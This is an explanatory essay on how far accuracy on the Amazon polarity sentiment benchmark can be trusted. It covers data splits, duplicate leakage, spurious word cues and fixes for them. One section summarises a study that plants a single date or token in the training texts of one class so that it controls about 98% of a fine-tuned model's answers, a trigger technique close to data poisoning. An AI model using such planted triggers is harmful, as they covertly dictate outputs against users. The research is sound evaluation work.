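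Gorman and Bedrick compared the taggers with McNemar's test, which considers only the words that one tagger gets right and the other gets wrong. If the two are equally good, each should get about half of those words right. On the standard split, the six taggers ranked in the published order, and every difference was significant. They then made 20 random splits, retrained the taggers on each, and used a stricter significance threshold to allow for the number of tests. Four of the five differences between neighboring taggers in the ranking were still significant in at least 19 of the 20 splits. The exception was the Stanford tagger's lead over LAPOS, which was 97.35% to 97.22% on the standard split. The Stanford tagger was significantly better in only one random split and was less accurate in two.

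Random re-splits are less useful for Amazon polarity because its test set is large. At 95% accuracy, the standard error on 400,000 reviews is √(0.95 × 0.05/400,000), or 0.03 percentage points, so a model's scores on two random test sets would rarely differ by more than 0.1 points. With 25,000 test reviews, as in IMDB, that margin rises to 0.4 points. Szymański and Gorman (2020) use cross-validation on several datasets to estimate the probability that one model will beat another, or that the two are equivalent for practical purposes. The probability of equivalence is more useful here, since even a trivial difference is likely to be statistically significant with 400,000 reviews.

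Gorman and Bedrick also found that accuracy was slightly higher on the random splits than on the standard one. They suggest this is because they shuffled individual sentences. In the standard split, the word "asbestos" occurs 15 times in one training article and only once in the whole test set. Shuffling sentences would have put parts of that article in both sets. Similarly, the random split in Amazon polarity puts reviews of the same product, and reviews by the same writer, in both sets.

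### Keeping writers, periods and categories apart

Nobody seems to have published a split of Amazon polarity by product or writer, but there are good experiments on related Amazon reviews. *WILDS* (2020) is a collection of ten datasets in which the test data differ from the training data in some realistic way. In its Amazon dataset, the training and test reviews come from different writers. *WILDS* also reports experiments with splits by year and by product category. In *Sentiment analysis under temporal shift* (2018), Lukes and Søgaard trained logistic regression on reviews from different periods and tested it on reviews from 2012 to 2014.

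| What differs | Model and task | Closer match to the test reviews | Poorer match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | DistilBERT (a smaller BERT), five star ratings | 74.7% on other reviews by the training writers | 71.9% on reviews by new writers |
| Period | Logistic regression, two classes | 87.7%, trained on 2008–2011 | 85.9%, trained on 2001–2004 |
| Category | BERT, five star ratings | 83.0% on clothing, trained on clothing | 75.2%, trained on four other categories |
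| Category | BERT, five star ratings | 78.8% on pet supplies, trained on pet supplies | 76.8%, trained on four other categories |

The 2.8-point gap between familiar and new writers is probably real. The researchers assigned writers to the two groups at random, and a second pair of test sets gave a gap of 3.0 points. But every writer in this dataset had at least 150 reviews, while the average user in the source of Amazon polarity had about five. A model therefore has much less chance to learn the habits of most writers in Amazon polarity, and the gap there should be smaller.

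The differences between individual writers were much larger. Accuracy on the new writers ranged from 12% to 100%, with a tenth percentile of 53.8%. With 75 reviews per writer, the tenth percentile would have been 65.4% if writers had differed only by chance. For familiar writers it was 57.3%, so unfamiliarity explains only a small part of the low scores. Some people's reviews may be a poor guide to their ratings.

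*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) offers another explanation: the same words go with different ratings depending on the writer. A strict reviewer may give three stars to something "good", while a generous one gives it five. Giving a model 20 other reviews by the same writer, without their ratings, alongside each review raised both average accuracy and accuracy at the 10th percentile of writers. Rating habits should matter less in Amazon polarity, which has no 3-star reviews and gives 4 and 5 stars the same label.

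Lukes and Søgaard attribute part of the 1.8-point loss from older training data to words whose association with praise changed. "Incredible" ranked ninth among the words and phrases that counted toward a positive label in the classifier trained on reviews from 2001, but 126th in the one trained on reviews from 2008. The older training data also shared less vocabulary with the test reviews. When Lukes and Søgaard gave every model the same 5,000 words and word pairs, the models trained on older data still did worse, so new vocabulary isn't the whole explanation. They sampled the reviews at random, so a change in the share of positive reviews could also have contributed.

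BERT was less sensitive to time. In *WILDS*, a BERT model trained on reviews from 2000 to 2013 scored 75.0% on those years and 76.0% on 2014 to 2018. The later reviews were easier, which hid a small loss from the passage of time. A model trained on reviews from the later period scored up to 1.1 points higher on them.

Differences in difficulty were even larger between product categories. After training on books, films and television, home and kitchen goods, and electronics, BERT scored 75.4% on those four categories, 91.2% on gift cards and 72.6% on software. Because some categories are harder than others, the last two figures don't show how much the change of category mattered. For clothing, the researchers could compare two models on the same reviews, and the one trained on clothing scored 7.8 points higher. In most other categories the gain was small or absent, though some of the comparison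 models had less training data, which would hide a gain. Training on all four categories worked slightly better on most new categories than training on the same number of book reviews. Accuracy on Amazon polarity, which includes many reviews of books, films and music albums, is therefore a doubtful guide to accuracy on clothing reviews.

### Splitting by length or similarity

A split can also make the test texts unlike the training texts without sorting them by author or topic. In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) compared three ways of splitting the data for seven language tasks. The first was random, and the second put the longest tenth of the texts in the test set. For the third, which they call adversarial, they represented each text as a point in space, picked one point at random and used its nearest neighbors as the test set, so the training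 data lacked a whole cluster of similar texts.

They also tested the models on new samples, such as headlines from a later year, and checked which split's scores were closest to those results. The table shows four of the tasks. Each score is the share of the possible improvement over guessing that the model achieved, calculated like Cohen's kappa.

| Task | Random split | Longest texts in test set | Adversarial split | New sample |
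|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting news headlines by subject | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |
| Predicting the emoji in a tweet | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
| Detecting two swapped words | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |

Random splits overestimated performance on new samples in all seven tasks, length splits in five and adversarial splits in four. The mean squared difference between results on the splits and results on the new samples was 0.030 for random splits, 0.015 for length splits and 0.011 for adversarial splits. The task of detecting swapped words accounts for more than half of the figure for random splits, but the three methods rank the same without it.

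On headlines and tweets, testing on the longest texts raised the score. A long headline contains more words that reveal its subject, and this evidently outweighed the lack of long headlines in training. Training on short Amazon polarity reviews and testing on long ones could also raise the score, so a high score on that split would not show that length cues are harmless.

### Whether hard splits measure the right thing

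Søgaard and colleagues argue that a benchmark should predict how well a model will do on the next batch of text, and that random splits don't. They prefer several independently collected test sets and recommend biased splits when those aren't available. The choice of test set can change which model scores higher. Removing the last layer of their part-of-speech tagger lowered its score from 0.962 to 0.952 on random splits but raised it from 0.927 to 0.930 on the new sample.

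The conclusion Søgaard and colleagues draw depends on what counts as the next batch. The tagger had trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, and its new sample came from Xinhua, the Chinese news agency. They consider the two sources the same kind of text. In support, they report that a simple classifier could tell the new sample from part of the original corpus 69% of the time, compared with 64% for two parts of that corpus. That is a reasonable check, but a reader of both publications might still expect a tagger to make more errors on one than on the other.

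*The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability* (2024) reached the opposite result for models that divide words into meaningful parts. In 19 languages, random splits predicted scores on new samples well, while adversarial splits underestimated them. But the new samples were also drawn at random, which favored the random splits. The two studies mainly disagree about which future texts a score should predict. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a literature review, concludes that the right split depends on the purpose of the evaluation.

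A model may score lower on a hard split because its training data lacked something useful or because the test texts are harder for any model. *WILDS* separates these causes by keeping the test texts fixed and changing only the training data, as in the clothing comparison. Ideally, both training sets are the same size and one comes entirely from the same source as the test texts. When that source has too few texts, that training set can be a mixture of texts from both sources.

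A grouped split is better than an adversarial one for investigating spurious cues because the experimenter chooses what to keep out of the training set. If accuracy falls when each product's reviews are all in the training set or all in the test set, the drop is related to products. A cluster in an adversarial split might contain negative reviews of one video game, reviews in an unusual style or near copies of a single text, and we could not tell from the score alone which of these lowered accuracy.

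The grouping also has to match the suspected cue. Keeping all reviews of a film on the same side of the split stops a model from using the film's title, but "Spielberg" will still appear on both sides in reviews of different films. Testing that cue requires grouping films by director. *SBR Data*, from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, provides a similar split for book recommendation, in which each reader's training and test books have no authors in common.

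### Copies on both sides

Leakage occurs when the training data contains test examples or near copies of them. It differs from a spurious cue because a model can exploit leakage without learning anything that applies to other reviews. Leakage is especially likely here because Amazon merges product reviews, and SNAP supplies a separate file listing products that may be duplicates.

The scale of the problem is clearer in a later collection of reviews from 1996 to 2014. McAuley's *Amazon product data* page lists 142.8 million reviews. Removing duplicates, which came mainly from near-identical products such as the VHS and DVD versions of a film, cut the collection by about 41%, to 83.68 million. Also removing identical reviews by different users, which can come from plagiarism or one person with several accounts, left 82.83 million, the version McAuley recommends for sentiment analysis. *Amazon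 Data*, a page in the documentation for the recommender-system toolkit LensKit, still warns that several files from the 2014 and 2018 collections contain duplicates.

Researchers have studied the effect on results more in recommender systems, which predict what a customer will like. Basaran, Ntoutsi and Zimek (2017) used the Amazon reviews as their case study in *Redundancies in data and their effect on the evaluation of recommendation systems*. A repeated review causes a different problem for a recommender system, which may have to predict a customer's opinion of a DVD when its data already include the same customer's rating of the VHS tape. The size of any effect on recommendations therefore doesn't carry over to sentiment classification.

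The 41% figure doesn't apply to Amazon polarity either. Merged products produce exact copies of reviews, but the dataset's creators removed reviews with identical titles and texts. Near copies remain, and none of these studies measured how common they are in Amazon polarity.

Audits of other datasets show that overlap between training and test sets is hard to interpret. In *Quantifying Train-Evaluation Overlap with Nearest Neighbors*, Kambhatla, Nguyen and Choi (2023) examined eleven language datasets. For each test text, they used a general-purpose language model to find the training text with the most similar meaning, and copied its label. They then compared RoBERTa's accuracy on test texts where the copied label was right with its accuracy on those where it was wrong.

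| Dataset | Accuracy of copying the nearest label | RoBERTa where the copied label is right | RoBERTa where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 72.8% | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| SST-2 | 78.9% | 98.7% | 88.6% |
| AG News | 89.8% | 98.4% | 69.5% |

These gaps don't prove that RoBERTa copies labels from similar training texts. Kambhatla and colleagues read 100 test examples from five datasets where the copied label was wrong, and most involved an ambiguous or incorrect label, which makes a text hard for any model.

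Comparing close and distant neighbors with the wrong label is a better test, because the closer ones should do more harm if the model is copying. On IMDB they did less. Among reviews whose nearest neighbor had the wrong label, RoBERTa scored 86.8% on roughly the third with the least similar neighbors and 92.3% on those with the most similar neighbors. On AG News, accuracy fell from 73.2% to 65.5%, which is consistent with copying but could also come from stories that belong to two categories. The evidence for copying is therefore weaker for film reviews than for news.

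Larson, Lim and Leach (2023), in *On Evaluation of Document Classification with RVL-CDIP*, looked for more literal overlap in 400,000 scanned tobacco industry documents. They matched each test document with the most similar training document in its category and inspected 1,086 pairs with high similarity. Of the inspected pairs above the median similarity for the whole test set, 64.1% were copies or shared a template. Half of all test documents are above that median, so at least 32% of the test set (0.5 × 64.1%) has a copy or a document with the same template in the training data.

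This figure can't be treated as the rate of copies, because two invoices from one company may share a template and still be different documents. A classifier used in an office would have to handle such invoices too. Larson and colleagues didn't retest the models without the overlapping documents, so their audit shows that the overlap could have inflated accuracy a lot, but not how much it did.

### Finding near copies

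Exact matching misses near copies, which arise when a writer corrects a typo, adds a postscript or posts the same paragraph about each film in a series with a different title. Comparing every test review in Amazon polarity with every training review would catch these cases, but it would take 1.44 trillion comparisons.

A common solution starts by lowercasing each review, removing its punctuation and breaking it into overlapping runs of, say, five words. The similarity of two reviews is the number of distinct runs they share divided by the number that occur in either one. An average review of 91 words has 87 runs. Changing one word in the middle replaces five of them, so the two versions share 82 runs out of 92, a similarity of 0.89. Adding a 20-word postscript to the original instead gives a similarity of 0.81. Changing ten words spread well apart gives 0.27, so this method detects light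 editing but not paraphrase.

Hashing makes the search fast. A hash function turns each run of words into a random-looking number that is always the same for that run. If a program keeps only the smallest number for each review, the probability that two reviews have the same smallest number equals their similarity, apart from rare accidental matches. Repeating this with 100 hash functions gives each review a signature of 100 numbers. The program then cuts the signature into 20 blocks of five and compares only reviews that have at least one identical block in the same position. The probability that it compares two reviews with similarity *s* is 1 − (1 − *s*⁵)²⁰, which is over 99.9% for a similarity of 0.8, 47% for 0.5 and 0.6% for 0.2.

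A single similarity cutoff won't suit every review. A 20-word review has only 16 five-word runs, and changing one word in the middle lowers its similarity to the original to 0.52. Two reviews that quote the same song lyrics may score high even though their opinions differ. Someone should read a sample of pairs at each level of similarity, separately for short and long reviews, before deciding what counts as a near copy.

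Near copies are also likely to be more common among the negative reviews in Amazon polarity, because balancing the classes kept 44% of the source's negative reviews and a far smaller share of its positive ones. If a negative test review has one near copy in the source, that copy has about a 40% chance (0.44 × 0.9) of being in the training set. For a positive review, the chance is about 7%. These figures assume that the dataset's filters affected both classes alike, but the difference is large enough that any audit should report the rate of near copies separately for each class.

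### How much leakage can add

Let *d* be the share of test reviews with a copy or near copy in the training set. The reported accuracy is a weighted average:

observed accuracy = *d* × accuracy on duplicates + (1 − *d*) × accuracy on clean reviews

Suppose a model scores 95% overall and 99% on the duplicates. If *d*, the share of duplicates, is 5%, its accuracy on the other reviews is (0.95 − 0.05 × 0.99)/0.95 = 94.8%. The table gives the result for other assumed values of *d*.

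| Share of duplicates | Accuracy on clean reviews | Error rate on clean reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.0% | 5.0% |
| 5% | 94.8% | 5.2% |
| 20% | 94.0% | 6.0% |
| 40% | 92.3% | 7.7% |

Leakage is unlikely to explain most of a high score on Amazon polarity. More than half of the test set would have to duplicate training reviews for accuracy on the rest to be only 90%.

Duplicates shared between the training and test sets can change which of two models looks better. Suppose that 20% of the test reviews are duplicates, that a large model scores 95.0% overall and 99.5% on duplicates, and that a small model scores 94.6% overall and 95.0% on duplicates. On the other 80% of reviews, the large model scores 93.9% and the small one 94.5%.

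The formula also gives a rough estimate of *d* for the dataset's first release, on which the larger character network scored 96.34%, compared with 94.49% after the correction. If the network labeled every duplicate correctly and was equally accurate on clean reviews in both versions, *d* was (96.34 − 94.49)/(100 − 94.49), or about 34%. The same calculation for the version with ratings from one to five stars gives 35%. The dataset's size changed at the same time, but the agreement between the two estimates supports the view that repeated reviews caused the original high scores.

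Accuracy on clean reviews only approximates what the model would have scored without leakage, because duplicated reviews may be easier or harder than others. The model would also have classified many of the duplicates correctly without having seen a copy. If it scores 99% on them but would have scored 96% without the copies, leakage at a *d* of 5% adds only 0.05 × 3, or 0.15 points, to its reported accuracy. Measuring this effect requires removing the copies from the training set, retraining the model and testing it on the same reviews.

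Copies of a review can also share a wrong label. If a buyer mixed up the ends of the star scale, a model that memorises the training copy will give the test copy the same wrong label, and this counts as correct. Accuracy on duplicates can therefore be higher than that of a reader who judges the sentiment of every review correctly.

### A grouped re-split of Amazon polarity

Products are the most promising groups for a new split of Amazon polarity, because so many test reviews must share a product with a training review. The average product in the source has 14 reviews, and the training set contains about a tenth of the source. If selection had been even, a test review of such a product would have about a three in four chance of at least one companion in the training set. The benchmark has no product numbers, so the work begins with recovering them:

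1. Download SNAP's file of all reviews and its list of possible duplicate products.
2. Put the titles and texts in both datasets into the same form, with identical treatment of capitals, spaces and quotation marks. Match them by a hash of the title and text together.
3. Search for the remaining reviews by runs of words. Report the share matched in each class, and leave out the reviews that still have no match.
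4. Treat products as one group if they share a matched review or SNAP lists them as possible duplicates. Inspect the largest groups, since one generic review could join unrelated products.
5. Choose groups at random until they contain enough reviews of each class for a test set, and then balance the classes.
6. Remove from the training set any near copy of a test review.

To keep both products and writers separate, one can split the reviews by product and then delete every training review by someone who also wrote a test review. The comparison model's training set should shrink by the same amount. Deleting reviews is easier than grouping them by both product and writer, because one person who reviews two products links them, other reviewers link those products to more, and most of the dataset may end up in a single group.

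Comparing the new score with the published one would mix the effect of the split with differences in difficulty and training size. A fairer comparison divides the reviews of the held-out products into two halves, so that no review in one half has a near copy in the other, and uses one half as the test set. One model trains only on reviews of other products. A second model of the same type trains on the same number of reviews, with the same class balance, but some of them come from the other half. If the first model scores 94.2% and the second 94.8%, training on other reviews of the same products adds 0.6 points. Repeating this with different held-out products would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

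## Breaking the link between a cue and the label

Held-out data in which the cue no longer predicts the label provides a more direct test than a split by product. A product split can't show whether a model relies on a word such as "book" or "refund", because the word will be common in both the training and test data. If a model does badly on the new data, but a second model trained without the correlation does well on it, the first model was relying on the cue. The tester can build such data by selecting existing reviews or rewriting them.

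### Accuracy by group

Group accuracy is accuracy on one subset of the test data, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest of these. Overall accuracy can be high even when a model fails completely on a small group. Suppose a cue points to the wrong label in 2% of texts, and a model gets all of these wrong and 97% of the others right. Its overall accuracy is still 0.98 × 0.97 = 95.1%. In the Amazon polarity test set, that 2% would be 8,000 reviews.

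Splitting reviews by label and by whether they contain a cue gives four groups. The table shows invented results for "install", a word that could appear more often in negative reviews because software buyers complain more than other buyers.

| Group | Test reviews | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Negative, with "install" | 7,000 | 98% |
| Positive, with "install" | 3,000 | 80% |
| Negative, without it | 193,000 | 95% |
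| Positive, without it | 197,000 | 95% |

Overall accuracy is 94.9% and worst-group accuracy is 80%. On the 10,000 reviews with "install", the model scores 92.6%, partly because most of them are negative. Cue-balanced resampling removes that advantage by keeping all 3,000 positive reviews with the word and randomly picking 3,000 of the negative ones. Accuracy on this sample is 89%. If the tester instead reverses the proportions, so that 70% of the reviews with "install" are positive, accuracy is 85.4%. All three figures follow from the model's accuracy on the negative reviews with the word, 98%, and on the positive ones, 80%. Reporting these two group accuracies is more useful because readers can work out the score for any mix they expect.

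The 80% doesn't prove that "install" caused the errors, because positive reviews that describe a difficult installation before praising the product could be hard for any model. As with grouped splits, the tester needs a comparison model, trained on the same number of reviews but with "install" balanced between the classes.

Worst-group accuracy also tends to look too low when the groups are small. With 16 groups of 100 texts and a true accuracy of 90% in every group, the standard error for each group is 3 points, and the lowest of the 16 measured accuracies will be about 85% on average by chance alone. Ten cues and a label define 2,048 groups, so it makes sense to choose a few cues before looking at the results.

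### Making "book" positive and "movie" negative

Chew and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on Amazon polarity. To save computing time, they drew random samples of 50,000 training reviews and 50,000 test reviews. They created a biased version by removing every negative review that contained "book" and every positive review that contained "movie". They chose these words because both are frequent and RoBERTa represents them similarly before any training on reviews.

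They trained one RoBERTa model on the biased reviews and another on an ordinary random sample of the same size. They tested both on data with the same bias and on ordinary reviews containing at least one of the two words. The results are averages over three training runs.

| Training reviews | Accuracy on data with the same bias | Accuracy on ordinary reviews containing "book" or "movie" |
|---|---|---|
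| Biased sample | 95.7% | 53.3% |
| Ordinary sample | 94.8% | 95.6% |

The important comparison is between 53.3% and 95.6%, because both come from the same reviews. A model that labeled reviews only by "book" and "movie" would score about 50% if each word were equally common in both classes, so the biased model apparently used little else when either word appeared.

Accuracy on data with the same bias did not reveal this. The two models were only 0.9 points apart, and the one that failed on ordinary reviews scored higher. As with "performances" in the toy example, the model depended on a cue that had added little to its accuracy.

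For these words at least, the bottom row of the table is evidence that accuracy on Amazon polarity is not inflated, although the experiment is sometimes taken as evidence that it is. The model trained on ordinary reviews did slightly better on ordinary reviews containing "book" or "movie" than on the biased test data. The filter caused the failure. The 95.6% averages over both words and both labels, so it could hide a milder problem. A model slightly biased toward "negative" when a review contains "movie" would lose accuracy on positive film reviews and gain some on negative ones. Separate figures for the four combinations of word and label would show whether this happens.

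The result was similar for online comments labeled toxic or non-toxic. When every training comment containing "people" was toxic, RoBERTa scored 86.5% on data with the same bias and 50.3% on ordinary comments containing the word. After ordinary training, it scored 85.2% and 82.2%, respectively.

### What happened to the two words inside the model

Chew and colleagues also looked at how training on the biased reviews changed RoBERTa's representation of the words. They gave the model one word at a time and averaged the outputs of its last layer to get a vector for each word. They then found the words whose vectors pointed in the most similar direction.

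| Word | Nearest neighbors before training | Nearest neighbors after biased training |
|---|---|---|
| movie | film, music, online, picture | baffled, flawed, overwhelmed, disappointing |
| book | cook, store, feel, meat | benefited, perfect, reassured, amazingly |

"Movie" had moved in among words of criticism and "book" among words of praise. To put a number on this, Chew and colleagues defined a spurious score. They took a word's 100 nearest neighbors before and after training, and gave each neighbor to a reference model trained on ordinary reviews. If *f* is the reference model's probability for one of the two labels, and *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the *i*th neighbors before and after training, the score is

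(1/100) × Σ |*f*(*a*ᵢ) − *f*(*b*ᵢ)|

The score for "movie" was 67.4% after biased training and 0.09% after ordinary training. For "film", which the filter did not target, it was 0.03% in both cases. The model had learned something about the word "movie" that it did not apply to a near synonym, so replacing "movie" with "film" in the test reviews might remove many of the errors.

Real correlations are rarely perfect, so Chew and colleagues repeated the analysis with the chosen label on 80% or 90% of the reviews containing each word. The representations of the two words still moved apart, one toward praise and the other toward criticism, and the effect grew with the strength of the bias. They show this in plots but don't report accuracy, which matters most for a benchmark. At 80%, one in five reviews with the word contradicts the cue, so a model can reduce its training errors by learning from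 the rest of the text. Its accuracy on ordinary reviews could be anywhere between 53% and 96%.

They also used the spurious score to search for natural cues in unfiltered data. They no longer had a reference model known to be unbiased, so they used the trained model instead. Three annotators then judged, by majority vote, whether each high-scoring word was causally related to the label. In Amazon polarity, the annotators judged 50% of the top 10 words to be spurious, and 40% of both the top 20 and the top 50.

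The words confirmed as spurious include "liberal", "reverted" and "washed", but also "flashy", "average" and "empty", which reviewers can use to express an opinion. The share of spurious words may therefore be lower than 40%. More importantly, the score comes from words presented alone. Chew and colleagues don't report accuracy on the reviews that contain these words, so the list is a good source of candidates for a group test but is little help in estimating how much the words raise or lower accuracy.

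### Which cue a model learns when two coincide

In the biased reviews, the word "book" and the expressions of praise both predicted the label, and RoBERTa learned the word. In 2026, researchers studied more generally which of two such cues a model learns, by training a small open language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on pairs of text properties that always occurred together. For example, one class might contain Spanish computer code and the other English prose. When they then tested the model on Spanish prose and English code, they found that it had learned to recognise the language rather than the code.

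They covered 37 features, including the use of capital letters, a formal style, an emotional tone and false statements. They trained on each of the 663 workable pairs, out of 666 possible, in both arrangements, for a total of 1,326 contests. For example, one arrangement set Spanish code against English prose, and the other set English code against Spanish prose. They measured the outcome in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds the model gave to one answer over the other, averaged over the two new combinations.

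The outcome of a contest between two features depended largely on the difference in their strengths, where each feature's strength is a single number, like a chess rating. Strengths estimated without data from a particular pair still predicted the winner of that pair 92.4% of the time for models that had all their parameters retrained. Properties visible throughout a text, such as its language or the replacement of letters by digits, were among the strongest features, and the presence of false statements was among the weakest. In one case, training had paired an emotional tone with false statements and a flat tone with true ones. The model kept sorting texts by tone, even when every sentence in a flat-toned passage was obviously false.

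Natural review data don't pair features perfectly, so the researchers also added counterexamples, texts in which the two features disagreed and the label followed the weaker one. The absolute number of counterexamples mattered, not their share of the training data. If that holds for reviews, Amazon polarity's size is an advantage. A word that occurs in 100,000 training reviews and is 95% positive still appears in 5,000 negative reviews that can correct the model, whereas a dataset of 2,000 reviews might have two or three. More data from the same source may therefore reduce a model's reliance on the correlation, even though the correlation itself is no weaker.

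The researchers acknowledged that language models wrote and labeled the passages, AI agents carried out most of the experiments, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. They thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, but put the chance that the overall story was right at around 80%. The 37 features also don't include praise versus criticism, so the study doesn't show which features would beat sentiment.

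### One word can control the answer

Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, inserted cues that no reader would connect with the label. They trained their models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves computation by leaving the original parameters fixed and training small added matrices. A setting called the rank determines the size of these matrices. In one experiment, they inserted a single date at a random place in every training text of one class. They then inserted such a date in all 25,000 test texts, whatever the label.

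| Training data | Test texts labeled class 0 | Test texts labeled class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No added date | 14,003 | 10,997 |
| Date in every class 0 text | 24,686 | 314 |
| Date in every class 1 text | 512 | 24,488 |

One date was enough to determine about 98% of the answers. Country names and fragments of web-page code produced similar results.

Other experiments compared accuracy on test data containing the cue with accuracy on clean data. On IMDB, with added dates making up 10% of the length of half the training texts in one class, accuracy was 20.1 points higher with the cue for a model with 22 million parameters, but only 0.95 points higher for Llama 3 with 8 billion, both at the lowest rank. The difference was 12.3 points for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, so larger models are not necessarily less affected by the cue.

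Mateos Salles and colleagues call this difference "accuracy degradation", but it measures how much a helpful cue raises the score. It cannot exceed the model's error rate on clean data, so a model that scores 96% on clean reviews can gain at most four points, even if the cue determines every answer. A small difference is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores the cue. Putting the cue in texts of the opposite class, as in the experiment with the dates, is a much better test.

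These experiments don't show that ordinary review benchmarks contain such cues. Mateos Salles and colleagues checked how well individual words predict the label in unaltered IMDB reviews, leaving out words found in fewer than 50 reviews, and most words were very poor predictors. The experiments are more relevant to someone assembling a new dataset. Someone who takes positive reviews from one website and negative reviews from another might accidentally leave a date format or a piece of page code in only one of the two sets.

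### Repairing a model that has learned the cue

Chew and colleagues tried several ways to prevent or undo the failure on "book" and "movie". Four of their methods use only the biased reviews and limit how much training on them can change RoBERTa. The theory is that the original model, which was not trained on sentiment labels, still represents "movie" as a word about films. For comparison, they also retrained only the last layer of the model that had already learned the cue, using ordinary reviews.

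| Method | Same bias | Ordinary reviews with the words |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training on biased reviews | 95.7% | 53.3% |
| Train only the final classification layer | 89.5% | 77.3% |
| Penalise changes in the representations of words | 92.9% | 85.7% |
| Penalise changes in the model's parameters | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Train added input vectors and the final layer | 94.2% | 92.9% |
| Retrain the last layer on 5% of an ordinary sample | 93.6% | 83.1% |
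| Retrain the last layer on a full ordinary sample | 93.4% | 88.9% |
| Normal training on ordinary reviews | 94.8% | 95.6% |

Penalising changes in the parameters recovers 38 points of accuracy on the ordinary reviews and loses 0.4 on the biased ones, but the strength of the penalty is hard to choose. Chew and colleagues found that a stronger penalty slightly lowered accuracy on biased data while greatly raising it on ordinary reviews. A developer whose held-out data had the same bias would see only the drop in accuracy and would probably choose no penalty.

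The damaged model's internal representation still contained enough information about sentiment for a retrained last layer to classify 88.9% of the ordinary reviews correctly. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* also retrains the last layer, using held-out data in which the correlation is broken, to measure how much information about genuine features a network retains. But a developer with a full sample of ordinary reviews could train on them from the start, which works better here.

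Another repair changes the instructions that a language model receives during training. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Inoculation Prompting* on restaurant reviews with sentiment scores from 0 to 4. They filtered the training set so that reviews mentioning ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 0 to 2, and reversed the pattern in the test set. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with an added instruction that described the spurious rule, for example that reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment than others. They left the instruction out at test time.

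The model trained with the instruction relied on ambiance less than one trained without it, probably because the instruction already accounts for the pattern, so training does less to build it into the model's normal behavior. The best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the spurious correlation. Instructions about an irrelevant category, such as shoe size, worked much less well. Results were averages over at least ten training runs.

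The test was favorable in some respects, since each review came with tags listing the subjects it mentioned, which made the rule easy to identify. A second experiment, with food as the cue and no tags, also succeeded. As a side effect, however, the repaired model followed the ambiance rule more than the unrepaired one did when Wichers and colleagues asked it to use that rule. The method also requires knowing the cue in advance. Someone who knows it can usually balance the training data instead, unless there are too few counterexamples.

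### Rewriting held-out reviews

Selecting existing reviews works only if the dataset contains the right ones. To test whether a model depends on a director's name, one needs reviews that criticise that director's films, and there may be very few. A counterfactual edit creates such a review by reversing the opinion in an existing one and leaving the rest unchanged.

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to edit 2,500 IMDB reviews so that the opposite label fit. None of the reviews came from the longest fifth of the collection. The workers had to keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. They replaced adjectives, added qualifications or changed a stated rating from 3 stars out of 10 to 8. Some edits were subtler, such as saying that a film's world "is supposed to be fantastic"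 instead of "is fantastic", or putting sarcastic quotation marks around a word of praise.

The researchers then tested several classifiers on 488 original reviews and their edited versions. The support vector machine (SVM) in the table is another simple classifier that uses weighted word counts, and the LSTM reads the text in both directions. Each cell gives percent accuracy on the original reviews, then on the edited ones.

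| Model | Trained on 1,707 originals | Trained on 19,000 originals | Trained on 1,707 originals and their edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 74.9 → 47.3 | 84.3 → 42.8 | 86.1 → 91.2 |
| SVM | 80.0 → 51.0 | 87.8 → 60.9 | 83.7 → 87.3 |
| LSTM | 79.3 → 55.7 | 86.3 → 68.0 | 81.5 → 92.0 |
| BERT | 87.4 → 82.2 | 93.2 → 88.3 | 88.5 → 95.1 |

The simpler models scored close to or below chance on the edited reviews. Extra training data made Naive Bayes better on the original reviews but worse on the edited ones. BERT lost only about five points. Amazon polarity figures from word-count models should therefore be treated as more fragile than those from pretrained models.

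Spurious cues explain some of these losses. The simple classifiers gave large positive weights to "romantic" and "life" and large negative ones to "horror" and "script", and editors had no reason to change such words. But a word-count classifier that had learned only genuine cues would also fail on "supposed to be fantastic", because it would still count "fantastic" as positive. The fall from 80.0% to 51.0% therefore reflects both reliance on spurious words and an inability to read qualifications and sarcasm.

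Another experiment gives a rough idea of how well the unedited text predicts the label. Kaushik and colleagues removed from the training reviews every passage that an editor had changed, trained models on the rest, and tested them on complete original reviews. The three simpler models scored 58% to 60%, and BERT scored 49%. The remaining text appears in both versions of each review, so it must fit either opinion, and the simpler models' eight to ten points above chance probably come mostly from spurious cues. The same models scored 75% to 80% after training on complete reviews, so this signal is comparatively weak.

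Adding edited reviews to the training data breaks the correlations. If "horror" appears in 300 negative and 100 positive reviews, adding an edited version of each with the opposite label gives 400 of both. The fair comparison is with a BERT model trained on about 3,400 original reviews, as many as the originals and edits combined. That model scored 90.2% on original reviews and 86.1% on edited ones. Training on the combined set instead lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on the originals and raised it by 9 points on the edits.

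### Edited reviews of Amazon products

The published test closest to an edited version of Amazon polarity uses book reviews from the Kindle store. In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, Wang and Culotta (2020) labeled these reviews by the same star rule as Amazon polarity and split them into sentences. They trained logistic regression on 10,000 of the sentences and tested it on 500 others, before and after people edited them to reverse the sentiment. They did the same with IMDB, once with full reviews and once with single sentences. Across the three datasets, accuracy was 10 to 37 points lower on the edited texts.

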